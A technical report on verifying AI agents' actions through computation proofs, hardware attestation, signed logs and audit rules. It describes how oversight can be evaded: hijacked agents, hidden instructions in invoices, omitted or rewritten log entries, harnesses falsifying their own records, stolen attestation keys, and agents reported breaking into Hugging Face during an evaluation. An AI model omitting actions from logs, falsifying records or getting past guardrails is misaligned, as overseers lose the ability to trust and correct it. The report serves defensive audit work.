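Without a live verifier, a dishonest prover can generate commitments in private, compute the challenges each would draw, and keep one whose challenges miss its error. If each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻⁸⁰, a computer making a billion attempts a second for a year has about a 1 in 38 million chance of success. Designers usually want a larger margin. Solberg gives an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for each attempt. This figure includes the effect of a puzzle that takes the prover about a billion hash computations to solve before it can learn which positions the verifier will check.

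### What an accepted proof establishes

Soundness means that a false statement passes verification only with negligible probability. As Lim and Yong put it, a sound proof therefore establishes that an admissible witness exists for the encoded relation. This is narrower than saying that the claimed process ran.

A witness is a set of values, not an event, so the broker could compute its proof months after the payments, on a machine that had nothing to do with them. Song (2026) makes the same point in *FlashProve-Next* about a system for checking commercial language models. The system's proofs concern whether the provider has a suitable trace, and do not identify the processor that did the work.

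The existence of a witness can be trivial. The commitment in Gopalakrishna's system hides the order amount perfectly, so the same commitment could in principle open to any amount. An opening below the cap therefore exists even if the prover committed to $12.5 million, although nobody could feasibly find it. A useful proof has to show that the prover knew such an opening. Cryptographers call this stronger property knowledge soundness, and Gopalakrishna states the order limit in this form.

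The encoded relation may also differ from the computation its designers intended. Lim and Yong separate this question from whether an adversary can prove a false statement about the equations. In their own system, the equations for one step of the model accept a range of approximate results. Lim and Yong have not proved that every result in the range leads to the same output text. They also warn that testing with honest runs settles neither question, because a dishonest prover may choose a witness that no honest run would produce.

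Solberg's treatment of answer length shows why the choice of relation matters. If the equations required only that each word of an answer follow correctly from the words before it, the first half of a correct answer would also satisfy them. A server could then stop early to save money and still supply a valid proof. Sable therefore adds the rule for when the model must stop. Solberg also includes the random seed used to choose between possible next words, and lets the customer contribute to it so that the server cannot pick a seed to its own advantage.

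Arithmetic modulo a prime creates another gap. Modulo 31, for example, 33 and 2 are the same number. If a calculation can exceed the prime, a prover may be able to satisfy the equations with values that would be wrong in ordinary arithmetic. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and some of the sums inside a language model come within a factor of two of it. Solberg therefore proves a bound for each step to ensure that the numbers stay below the prime.

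All of this assumes that the proof system has no flaw and that the committed inputs are the real ones.

### Proving that an action followed a rule

Small rules take little computation to prove. In Gopalakrishna's measurements on one virtual processor, proving that a number lies within a 32-bit range takes 6.2 milliseconds, verifying the proof takes 1.0 millisecond, and the proof occupies 608 bytes. These are medians from a single logged run, which Gopalakrishna offers as evidence of feasibility. The order limit needs two range statements, so these figures may roughly double. If they do, proving a limit for each of the broker's 100,000 payments would take about 21 minutes on one such processor, and verifying the proofs would take less than four.

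The gateway, a small program without a language model, fetches the signed rule, issues the fresh number, verifies the proof and records the outcome. The agent that asked learns only that the order is within the limit. A hidden instruction that takes over the trading agent can make it write that an order complies, but cannot make it produce a valid proof of a false statement. In one test, none of 2,000 random forgeries passed. Gopalakrishna treats the test as a check of the software, since the security depends on the mathematics.

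The agent must not be able to choose the rule. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could register a cap so high that every order passes, and then prove compliance with it. In Gopalakrishna's design, a separate governance team signs each rule, and the gateway checks the signature each time it reads a rule.

Gabbay proposes extending the idea to other consequential actions. To approve an invoice or deploy code, an agent would attach a certificate of validity, which contains the proof and identifies the action, the policy, the public data and the approved settings for verification. The receiving system would check the certificate and reject the action if the check failed. It would not need to trust the agent, inspect its workings or repeat its calculations. Unlike a signature or a log, the certificate would show, before the action was taken, that the action met the stated condition.

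Somebody first has to write the policy as a predicate, a formal statement that is either true or false of each action. For the broker, the predicate might require every payment to have a grant with the same payee, the same amount and an earlier approval time. But if the agent pays Keller Ltd 4,200 euros twice for one invoice, both payments match the same grant, so both certificates verify. To catch the duplicate, the predicate would also have to require that each line of a grant cover only one payment, and the public data would have to include a list of the lines already used.

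Gabbay says that a certificate does not show that the policy was well chosen or that the software translating it into equations is free of errors. The proposal has not yet been measured, and Gabbay lists the computational overhead of proving as an open question. Gopalakrishna's results suggest that this overhead will not be the main obstacle for simple numerical limits. Writing the predicate is likely to be harder. "The fund suits this client" has no obvious translation into arithmetic, and Gopalakrishna excludes criteria that call for judgement. If a language model makes such a judgement, the operator can record the model's input and output but cannot prove that the judgement was right.

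### Proving a whole language model's run

Proving that a particular language model produced an answer takes far more computation, because the witness has to cover the arithmetic of every layer. In 2024 the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens, or word fragments. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would therefore take 18 days, which assumes a separate proof for every token. Solberg explains that a prover can wait for the complete answer and then check all its tokens in one pass through the model.

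Provers have also become much faster. Sable proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32.5 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU). Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents. All but 16 of the tokens were in the prompt, but the total length affects proving time much more than the split between prompt and output does. For 16,384 tokens, the time rose to about 398 seconds and the cost to 28 cents. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, though Solberg attributes part of the speedup to a newer processor. The measurements are Solberg's own, and the code is public.

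Producing the proof still took 50 times as long as computing the same 4,096 tokens with Solberg's software, and about 90 times as long as with a widely used serving program. The proof occupies 134.8 mebibytes and takes 18.8 seconds to verify on one processor core. Each proof also reveals a little about the model. After about 19,000 proofs, a recipient could reconstruct all the weights, so Solberg recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public.

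Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the weights secret. According to Solberg's comparison, it handles a model with about 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion, and its proofs are 18.8 megabytes. It processes 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens in 223 seconds, but by default each proof confirms only one token of the answer. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the prompt. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves complete answers from smaller models, at about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. Spreading the work over several machines raises the rate to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute.

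Verification time and proof size have not improved in the same way. When *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model, the proof took 388 seconds to produce but only 2.4 seconds to verify, and it occupied just 183 kilobytes. Sable's much larger proofs are practical for an auditor who examines a few answers, but hardly practical for a customer who receives one with every reply. Solberg plans to shrink them by proving that the verifier accepted the original proof, but has built only the first components.

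These systems also change the model slightly. Providers normally use floating-point arithmetic, where the order of additions affects the rounding. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with settings that should remove randomness, produced 80 different answers. A proof needs one correct result, so Sable and FlashProve use versions of the models that calculate with only whole numbers. On a standard collection of text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. On benchmarks of knowledge and arithmetic, its versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. A provider would have to serve customers the whole-number version for the proof to apply to the answers they received.

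If each of the broker's payments involved one model call of 4,096 tokens, proving all 100,000 calls with Sable would take about 2,570 GPU hours and cost $6,400 a month. The proofs would fill 14 terabytes and take a single core more than 500 hours to verify. They would show that the chosen model wrote each payment instruction in response to a given prompt, which would interest a customer who suspects the supplier switched to a cheaper model. They would not show that the payments had grants, because a model can compute an unauthorised payment instruction without arithmetic errors.

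## What does hardware attestation certify?

A hardware attestation is a statement, signed by a processor or cloud platform, that identifies the code loaded in an isolated environment. It is much faster to produce than a computation proof: a cloud platform can sign an attestation in about a tenth of a second, while Sable took a minute and a half to prove one model run. Unlike a computation proof, an attestation also identifies the machine it came from. But the verifier has to trust whoever made that machine, and she learns mostly which program ran.

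### From loaded code to a signed statement

The isolated environment, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), protects the code running in it from the machine's operator. The processor stops all other software, including the operating system, from reading or changing the TEE's memory, and usually encrypts it. Early designs protected a single program, but Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (a software-defined computer with its own operating system), so an agent's entire harness can run inside.

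Remote attestation lets somebody elsewhere check what is running there. Suppose the broker publishes the code of a payment gate, a program that forwards a payment to the bank only if it finds a matching grant. Under the procedure that Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe, an attested payment would go through these steps:

1. The broker loads the gate into the TEE. The platform hashes the code as it loads. The resulting digest, m, is the measurement.
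2. The gate receives an input x, such as a request to pay Keller Ltd 4,200 euros together with the grant, and produces an output r, such as the instruction to the bank.
3. The gate computes d = Hash(x, r) and hands d to the platform.
4. The platform signs m and d together, using a private key that the broker cannot read.
5. The auditor checks the signature against the platform maker's certificates. She compares m with the digest she computes from the published code, and recomputes d from the x and r she received.

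If the broker had removed the grant check before loading the gate, m would not match. If it had changed the amount in the record afterwards, d would not match.

The platform computes m itself, but it signs whatever d the program supplies. A program could hash an invented request and instruction, and the signature would still verify. To rule this out, the auditor must read the published code and confirm that it hashes the real request and instruction.

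A measurement taken at launch does not cover code that arrives later, such as a plug-in that the harness downloads on the third day of a run. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a partial remedy in Linux, which hashes files as programs open them and adds each digest to a protected register that only accepts additions. The verifier then has to judge a long list of files instead of one digest. Without such a list, a successful check is evidence only that the remote system started with the approved software in a genuine TEE (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, 2026).

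### Whom the verifier has to trust

Cryptography alone protects very little of this chain. The verifier also relies on several parties.

| Party | What the verifier relies on it for |
|---|---|
| Hardware maker or cloud platform | Measuring the code correctly and keeping the signing keys secret |
| Supplier of the expected measurement | Giving the digest of the program it claims to describe |
| Writers of the measured code | Leaving no flaw through which somebody else could take control |
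| Outside services that the code calls | Running the model or tool they advertise |
| Whoever has the machine in their possession | Not tampering with the hardware |

The table leaves out the machine's administrators as long as they work through software. *Kettle* (2026), which applies attestation to building software, treats the cloud provider's staff and the host's operating system as untrusted, but trusts AMD or Intel and their keys and firmware. This helps an auditor considerably, because an employee of the broker with full administrator rights could not secretly alter the gate while it runs. *Kettle* does not cover invasive physical attacks.

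Two of the experiments described below use Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which depend on the hypervisor, the software Amazon uses to divide a physical machine among customers. A verifier who accepts a Nitro attestation therefore trusts Amazon as both the cloud provider and the signer of the attestation.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls or answers and blocks those that break a rule. Customers of a remote agent usually cannot tell whether its developer runs the guardrail it advertises. Jin and colleagues built a system that lets the developer prove that it does, without revealing the agent. An open-source wrapper contains the guardrail and handles everything that passes into and out of the agent. The platform measures the wrapper before the developer loads the private agent into it.

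They tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages, running in a Nitro Enclave with GPT-5.1 as its model. The two guardrails were Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a fact-checking program that extracts claims from an answer and looks them up on the web. They also put the agent on Telegram, where other users could ask it for an attestation in the chat.

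The researchers simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the agent's response in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should. These trials confirm that the software performs its checks, but any change to hashed or signed data produces a mismatch, so they provide little evidence of how well the system would resist a more resourceful attacker.

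Running inside the TEE made each operation 25 to 38 per cent slower.

| Operation | Inside the TEE | Outside | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Agent's answer, safety test | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Loki check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| Agent's answer, fact-checking test | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

The percentages are rough because times varied widely between requests. Creating an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and verifying one took 5. At those speeds, attestations for all of the broker's 100,000 payments would take about 2.7 hours to create and less than nine minutes to verify.

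The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary instance that could run OpenClaw, because Nitro keeps the entire guardrail runtime in memory and the developer has to rent a larger machine. The absolute difference is small, about $140 a month compared with $8. Proving the broker's model calls with Sable would cost far more. However, Sable covers the model's own arithmetic, and in this experiment the models ran elsewhere.

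### A safeguard that ran and a safeguard that worked

Jin and colleagues also tested the guardrails' accuracy and found that Llama Guard recognised only 54 per cent of the unsafe examples (its recall) in ToxicChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The system could have issued a valid attestation for every unsafe example that Llama Guard missed.

A customer wants to know whether a harmful answer can reach her, but the attestation shows only that a specified program processed the answer. The program's error rate therefore matters more to her than the tampering trials. Of the examples that Llama Guard passed as safe, 13 per cent were unsafe. The reported figures imply that nearly a quarter of the test examples were unsafe, so that share would be lower in ordinary traffic, where unsafe content is rarer. Loki caught 81 per cent of the false statements in its test but also rejected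 39 per cent of the true ones.

Suppose the broker attests a filter that looks for hidden instructions in invoices, and the filter has the same recall of 0.54. If 20 invoices with hidden instructions arrive in a month, about nine will get through, each with a valid attestation. Recall can't be learned from the attestation, so somebody has to collect invoices, decide which ones contain hidden instructions, and count how many of those the filter finds.

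Attestation gives more assurance about the payment gate. Code can decide exactly whether a payee and an amount match a grant, so a correct gate that ran on genuine data also enforced the grant. Attestation is therefore most useful for rules that need the least judgement.

Recall measured on ordinary conversations is also weak evidence of how a guardrail will perform against a developer who wants to deceive. The guardrail has to be open source for the verifier to recognise its measurement, so a malicious developer can study it and design answers that get past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users with bad advice while presenting valid proofs. They warn against advertising the system as proof of safety. They recommend that verifiers insist on guardrails that have held up in research, shared benchmarks and adversarial testing, since few users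 can judge a guardrail from its code.

### Code and models outside the measurement

The developer loads the agent after the platform has measured the wrapper, so m is the same whichever agent runs. This keeps the agent private but also puts unmeasured material inside the protected area. If a flaw in the wrapper let the agent execute commands there, the agent could bypass the guardrail without changing m. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts and similar text that cannot execute, which would exclude developers who supply their own code.

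Every model in the experiment ran behind an external API, including the guardrail, Llama Guard. The wrapper reached Llama Guard through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model hosts. The wrapper can verify that it is connected to the genuine service, but not which weights produced the reply. A supplier could therefore substitute a cheaper model for the guardrail as well as for the agent. Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust these services.

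The attestation also covers only what passes through the wrapper, a limit it shares with signed logs.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that attestation ordinarily proves the integrity of the system underneath an agent's identity, but some designs also cover the agent's actions. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents AEGIS, a system for agents on supercomputers that attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. It also looks for patterns across agents that share a cluster. This is closer to what the broker's auditor wants to know, but the result depends on which actions AEGIS observes and how well somebody has translated the job into limits.

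### When the verifier cannot read the code

The broker may treat its gate as a trade secret and refuse to publish the code. The auditor then cannot compute the expected measurement and has to accept the digest the broker gives her. Imamura writes that the auditor can confirm only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE". Even with a valid attestation, the program might approve every payment it receives.

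Imamura's solution uses two further programs, both public and each running in its own TEE:

- A builder takes the secret source code, with digest h, and turns it into a working program with measurement m. Its attestation ties h to m.
- An automated auditor runs a set of checks on the same source code. Its attestation ties h to the results.

The human auditor confirms that h is the same in both attestations and that m matches the program the broker is running. She then knows, without having seen the source code, that the running program came from code with those results. Allen and colleagues add that tying an audit to a code digest also ties it to every attested output of that code, so she would not need a new audit for each payment.

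Imamura's prototype ran Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for common security flaws, in a TEE on an Intel processor. A clean scan is weak evidence that a payment gate is correct, since Bandit doesn't check the grant rule and would not flag a gate that ignores the approval time. A formal proof that the gate enforces the rule would be much stronger evidence, and the design allows for one, but somebody would first have to state the rule precisely, as with a computation proof.

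The developer also chooses which results to show, so it could run many audits and present only the favourable ones, each with a genuine attestation. Imamura therefore advises relying parties to specify in advance the audits they require. *Kettle* trusts source code only for its identity, because attestation shows which version went into a program but doesn't show the intent behind it.

### Tying a benchmark score to exact model weights

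A benchmark score is of little use to a customer who cannot tell whether it belongs to the model she is using. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) address this in *Attestable Audits* by running both the test and the model inside a TEE. The provider sends the encrypted weights, and an auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. Neither can see the other's material, so the provider cannot train the model on the questions. The TEE runs the test, signs a statement containing the score and the digests of the weights, test program and questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.

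When a customer later uses the model, another TEE checks that the weights match the published digest before loading them. Each reply comes with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the score. If the answer is harmful, the customer can use the attestation to show a regulator that it came from a model with a good score.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, in a Nitro Enclave. Schnabl and colleagues tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the results with those of an uncompressed copy on a GPU.

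| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Most of the extra cost comes from the lack of a GPU. The paper's summary gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that ratio is for ordinary processor cores without an enclave. Based on the prices in the table, the enclave costs 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with built-in TEE support to cut the overhead to about five times, but they had not built one.

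The attestation removes doubts about which model took which test, but it does not make the test more informative. An accuracy of 51.4 per cent on 500 questions has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, with or without a TEE. The attestation also does not correct the score of a model that recognised the test.

The system can also attest that a compressed model came from a particular full model, so that a provider can test the small version and serve the large one. Schnabl and colleagues treat the result as a valid approximation. Some caution seems warranted because the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU in their own tests, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once.

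For the broker, the score would apply to the weights, not the configured agent, so a good result on toxic language would be almost no evidence of how the agent handles payments. A more relevant test would run the whole agent, including its harness, and a simulated bank inside the TEE.

### What a TRACE record contains

Several companies want a common format for such evidence. OPAQUE, which sells TEE software, worked with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi to develop TRACE, a specification for hardware-attested records of AI agents. In August 2026, OPAQUE contributed TRACE to the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects.

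The package page for *TRACE v0.1* (2026) shows a sample record, which happens to be for an agent that processes payments. It contains:

- the agent's identifier, and the name, version and weights digest of its model
- the type of TEE and the measurement of the software in it
- the digest of the policy the agent ran under, and whether the system was enforcing it
- the sensitivity class of the data
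- the digest of the list of tool calls, and their number, which is three
- the origin of the software, the verdict of a named verifier, and a link to an entry in a public register

The record does not contain the tool calls, so an auditor who wants to know whom the agent paid has to get the list from the operator and check it against the digest. If the operator has lost the list, the auditor knows only that there were three calls. Similarly, the policy digest shows which policy was in force but not whether it was any good. The model in the sample is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights are not public, so an outsider could not recompute the model's digest and would have to trust it.

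TRACE's backers claim more than this. Aaron Fulkerson, OPAQUE's chief executive, told Infosecurity Magazine (2026) that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did". An Intel executive quoted by the Linux Foundation claimed proof that governance policies were enforced. The Intel claim is closer to what the format certifies, provided the measured software enforces policies correctly. Fulkerson's claim would require that every action went through that software and that the list of calls is detailed enough to reconstruct each one.

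OPAQUE also cited the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OPAQUE argued that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls remained in force. That is true, and a TRACE record could help investigators establish which settings the system had loaded, but the record would be valid even if the sandbox had a security flaw.

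The specification is an early draft, and later versions may not be compatible with it. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but this does not show how many companies use it to produce records. Neither the foundation nor OPAQUE has published a test of whether auditors can use those records.

### When the operator owns the machine

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a current server can extract secret keys from its TEE. SecurityWeek reported that the attack, TEE.fail, works against Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. It also yields attestation keys that an attacker can use against the equivalent protection on Nvidia's GPUs. These are the three hardware families that TRACE supports.

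Anyone with a stolen attestation key can sign a report containing the measurement of the published payment gate, even if the gate never ran, and the auditor's signature check will succeed. Stealing a key takes time alone with the machine. This is hard to get in a guarded data centre but easy for an operator that keeps the server in its own building, and that operator is often the party whose claims the auditor wants to check. Schnabl and colleagues wrote earlier in 2025 that memory encryption denies physical attackers access to data in use, which is a stronger claim than the evidence now supports.

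The manufacturers do not regard this as a defect they have to fix. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that Intel's protection does not cover such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that a real fix requires changing the processor itself, and considers it unrealistic to wait for one.

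Sakurai proposes checking who has custody of the machine instead. An organisation such as a cloud provider signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor in its data centres. The verifier rejects an attestation if its processor identifier does not match the certified one. This works even if attackers have extracted a key from their own server, because the manufacturer's certificate ties each key to its processor. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware. AMD already offers cloud providers a signing key that identifies them, and Intel has a similar scheme for owners of its processors.

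An auditor who examines last year's payments cannot tell from an attestation's signature whether the key had already leaked by then, or whether somebody used it last week to sign a backdated report. Recording a digest of each attestation in a public register when it is made, as TRACE provides for, would expose backdating, but not a report that the operator forged at the time.

The value of a certificate of custody depends on the organisation that signs it. Sakurai's design assumes that attackers cannot reach the organisation's machines and makes the organisation responsible for guarding them. If the broker signed such a certificate for a server in its own basement, the auditor would learn only that the broker has the machine. She would do better to require that the payment gate run in the data centre of a company with no stake in the payments.

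## Can a signed log show that nothing was left out?

A signed log can show that its entries have not changed since a certain date, but not that every action has an entry. An attested payment gate has the same limitation, because it records only the payments that pass through it. To find a missing entry, the auditor needs a record of the same actions from someone the audited party does not control.

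### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, each log entry's digest covers both the entry and the previous digest. Suppose the broker's agent makes three payments, and a toy hash multiplies the previous digest by 3, adds the payment amount in hundreds of euros, and keeps the last two digits.

| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keller Ltd, 4,200 euros | 3 × 0 + 42 = 42 | 42 |
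| 2 | Courier, 900 euros | 3 × 42 + 9 = 135 | 35 |
| 3 | Printer, 1,500 euros | 3 × 35 + 15 = 120 | 20 |

If somebody later changes the courier's 900 euros to 9,000, recomputing the digests gives 16 for the second and 63 for the third, which don't match the stored 35 and 20. With the toy hash, a forger could choose 10,900 euros instead, which also gives 35, but nobody can feasibly find such a substitute with SHA-256.

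The chain alone does not stop the broker, which keeps the log, from rewriting it. The broker can change the amount, replace the digests 35 and 20 with 16 and 63, and sign the log again with its own key. An outside checkpoint reveals the change. After the third payment, the auditor or another outsider stores the count of entries (3) and the latest digest (20). The rewritten log ends in 63, so it fails the comparison. If the broker deletes the last entry instead, the remaining two still form a valid chain, but the count is wrong.

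Brian Kuan, who wrote an open-source logging package for agents, also says in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* that an operator holding its own chain can delete an awkward day's records and reseal the rest. A checkpoint that only the operator holds therefore can't show a customer that the log is complete. Kuan has an interest in saying this because he hopes to earn money from a hosted checkpoint service, but the argument is still sound.

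A checkpoint protects only the entries that existed when the outsider stored it. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, tested this with a log of 600 entries and an outside checkpoint taken at entry 400. The checkpoint exposed a deletion that cut the log to 350 entries, but not one that cut it to 550. Even if the broker sends out a checkpoint every night, the broker can still rewrite the day's entries, about 3,300 payments, until that night's checkpoint goes out.

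More frequent checkpoints shorten that window but do not help with a payment that the harness never logged. If the harness does not log the courier's payment, the log has two entries, with digests 42 and 41. The auditor stores "2 entries, 41" as her checkpoint, and every later check will succeed.

An operator can reduce accidental gaps by logging each action before it runs. Zhou's system for coding agents saves its decision to disk before it lets an action proceed, and blocks the action if saving fails. This adds about 85 milliseconds to a typical call. The system covers only actions that the harness submits to it, and Zhou assumes that the harness, the machine and the signing key are trustworthy. An entry can also lose detail about an action. In one of the two harnesses that Zhou connected, the software joined a command's arguments with spaces before hashing them, so a command with the arguments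 "Keller Ltd" and "Bonn" would leave the same entry as one with "Keller" and "Ltd Bonn".

### What makes a claim auditable

"Our agent only makes approved payments" is too vague for an auditor to test. Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies four elements in advance. For the broker, they might be:

- **The policy and its version.** Version 3 of the payment rule applies, so every payment needs a matching grant that a signed-in person approved beforehand.
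- **The actions and the period.** The claim covers every payment the agent made from the broker's account between 1 and 31 March.
- **The records and their writers.** The auditor needs the harness's log, the authorisation server's list of grants and the bank's list of payments, and must be able to obtain all three.
- **The decision rule.** It determines which verdict follows from which evidence.

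Zhao adapts these elements from assurance engagements, which an accountant may accept only if suitable criteria exist and the necessary evidence is obtainable.

The decision rule has three possible verdicts. The claim is CONTRADICTED if the records show that a payment within its scope broke the policy. If the breach is that something is missing, such as a grant, this verdict also requires the record that should contain it to be complete for the relevant period. The claim is SUPPORTED if there is evidence that the records captured every payment and each one complied. Otherwise, it is UNDECIDABLE, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

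Zhao illustrates the verdicts with an invented case about an agent that sends emails. It carries over to payments as follows.

| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's settings, with approval switched on | Claim undecidable | Settings show what the agent could do, not what it paid |
| The log, grant list and bank list agree on payment 19, and approval came first | Payment 19 complied | The claim still depends on all the other payments |
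| For payment 23, the log has a click in the chat window, and a complete grant list has no grant | Claim contradicted | The click is not a grant |
| Payment 31 has no grant number, and the server lost its list for that hour | Payment 31 undecidable | The lost list may have contained the grant |
| The signed log verifies and has three payments, but the bank lists four | Fourth payment undecidable | An employee may have used the same account |

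Zhao's treatment of the lost list differs from the PCAOB's advice to count an item without documents as a deviation because the two auditors have different aims. The PCAOB's auditor is deciding whether she can rely on the approval procedure, and a procedure that leaves no evidence gives her little to rely on. Zhao's auditor is trying to establish whether payment 31 broke the rule. She cannot determine this from a lost list, so she would report the loss separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

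### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that some evidence can never support such a claim, however carefully the auditor examines it. The proofs depend on a model with these assumptions:

- The agent and its operating team count as one audited party, which keeps its own log and can sign it. This party may leave actions out of the log but never invents any.
- An independent writer records accurately whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge its records.
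- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.

A "world" is one possible history of the month, including the records it left. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

A log shows that an agent made payments a and b, both with grants. The agent may also have made payment c without a grant, and the harness may have left it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so a rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict on the claim that every payment had a grant. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent made payment c, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable". Zhao's lemma states this for any two worlds that leave the same records but differ on whether the claim is true.

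Three corollaries follow.

1. **Coverage.** Suppose a violating payment could always have happened without changing the independent records that the rule reads. Then a sound rule never returns "supported". Either the claim is already false, or one can add a violating payment that the harness omits, which makes the claim false while the records stay the same.
2. **Authorisation.** Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each payee and amount, and the independent records do not show this for some payment. A sound rule again never returns "supported", because nobody may have given that approval. This applies if only the harness recorded the click, and also if the server stored the payee but not the amount.
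3. **Integrity and completeness.** Where the coverage corollary applies, signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints on the audited party's own entries do not help. An omitted payment changes none of them.

Refuting the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the records show one payment and a complete grant list contains no grant for it, the claim is false whatever the records leave out, even if the other 99,999 payments match. To support the claim, the auditor has to match all 100,000 payments and also show that the agent had no way to pay except through this bank. Ruling out other routes is harder because the auditor must know every account and credential the agent could have reached.

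The assumptions are stricter than real life, but some matter less than others. For example, a faulty harness may well record payments that never happened. Allowing for this only adds possible worlds, so the three corollaries would still hold, but the auditor would have to rely on the bank's list, not the agent's log, as evidence that an ungranted payment took place. It would be more damaging if the broker's administrators could edit the authorisation server's list, or if employees shared passwords, because the approval records would then no longer be independent evidence. Zhao has not tried the method on real records, and suggests a test in which researchers plant known violations and then delete some of the evidence.

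### What readers notice

An experienced reader might hope to notice a gap in a log without a second record to compare it with. In Hearsay, Dai and colleagues found no record that an outsider could check in any of sixteen agent frameworks. They also tested seals and readers, using the records from runs of five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks.

In one test, a coding harness called aider was given a hash chain over its own record and made to falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had computed the digests from the false text.

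Dai and colleagues made an altered copy of each of 115 records by removing, changing or inventing one item. They kept fixing the software that made the changes until a strong model, shown the original and the copy side by side, could pick out the altered one no more often than chance. Three language models and twenty people then judged single records without seeing the other version.

| Reader | Altered copies it called altered | Clean originals it called altered |
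|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Claude missed about half of the alterations, though the study rated it the best detector. Gemini found more but also flagged two in five of the clean records as suspect. Clumsier alterations would presumably have been easier to spot.

Readers had the most trouble detecting omissions. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of the 14 faithful ones. The samples are small, but there is no sign in them that either model could tell the difference. When the harness had invented a sentence, Claude caught all 14 cases and DeepSeek caught 11.

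The models were much better at diagnosis, and named the fault that the agent had worked on in 74 to 91 per cent of the runs. Each model also had to quote the passages that supported its answers and label those that rested on more than the agent's own words, but the share they labelled was 18 to 55 percentage points too high. A supervisor can therefore use such a model to find out what went wrong in a run, but should not rely on it to judge which parts of the record to believe.

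### A ledger outside the harness

A harness has to call the model and act on its environment, even if it leaves those actions out of its log. Dai and colleagues therefore recorded both in a separate ledger. A proxy recorded every request to the model and every reply, and a monitor recorded every process started and every file changed. The harness could not access the ledger and could reach the model only through the proxy.

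A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record to test for completeness and occurrence, as an auditor would. It treated items found only in the ledger as omissions, and items found only in the record as inventions or rewrites. Each record format needed its own short rule for splitting the file into items and a list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

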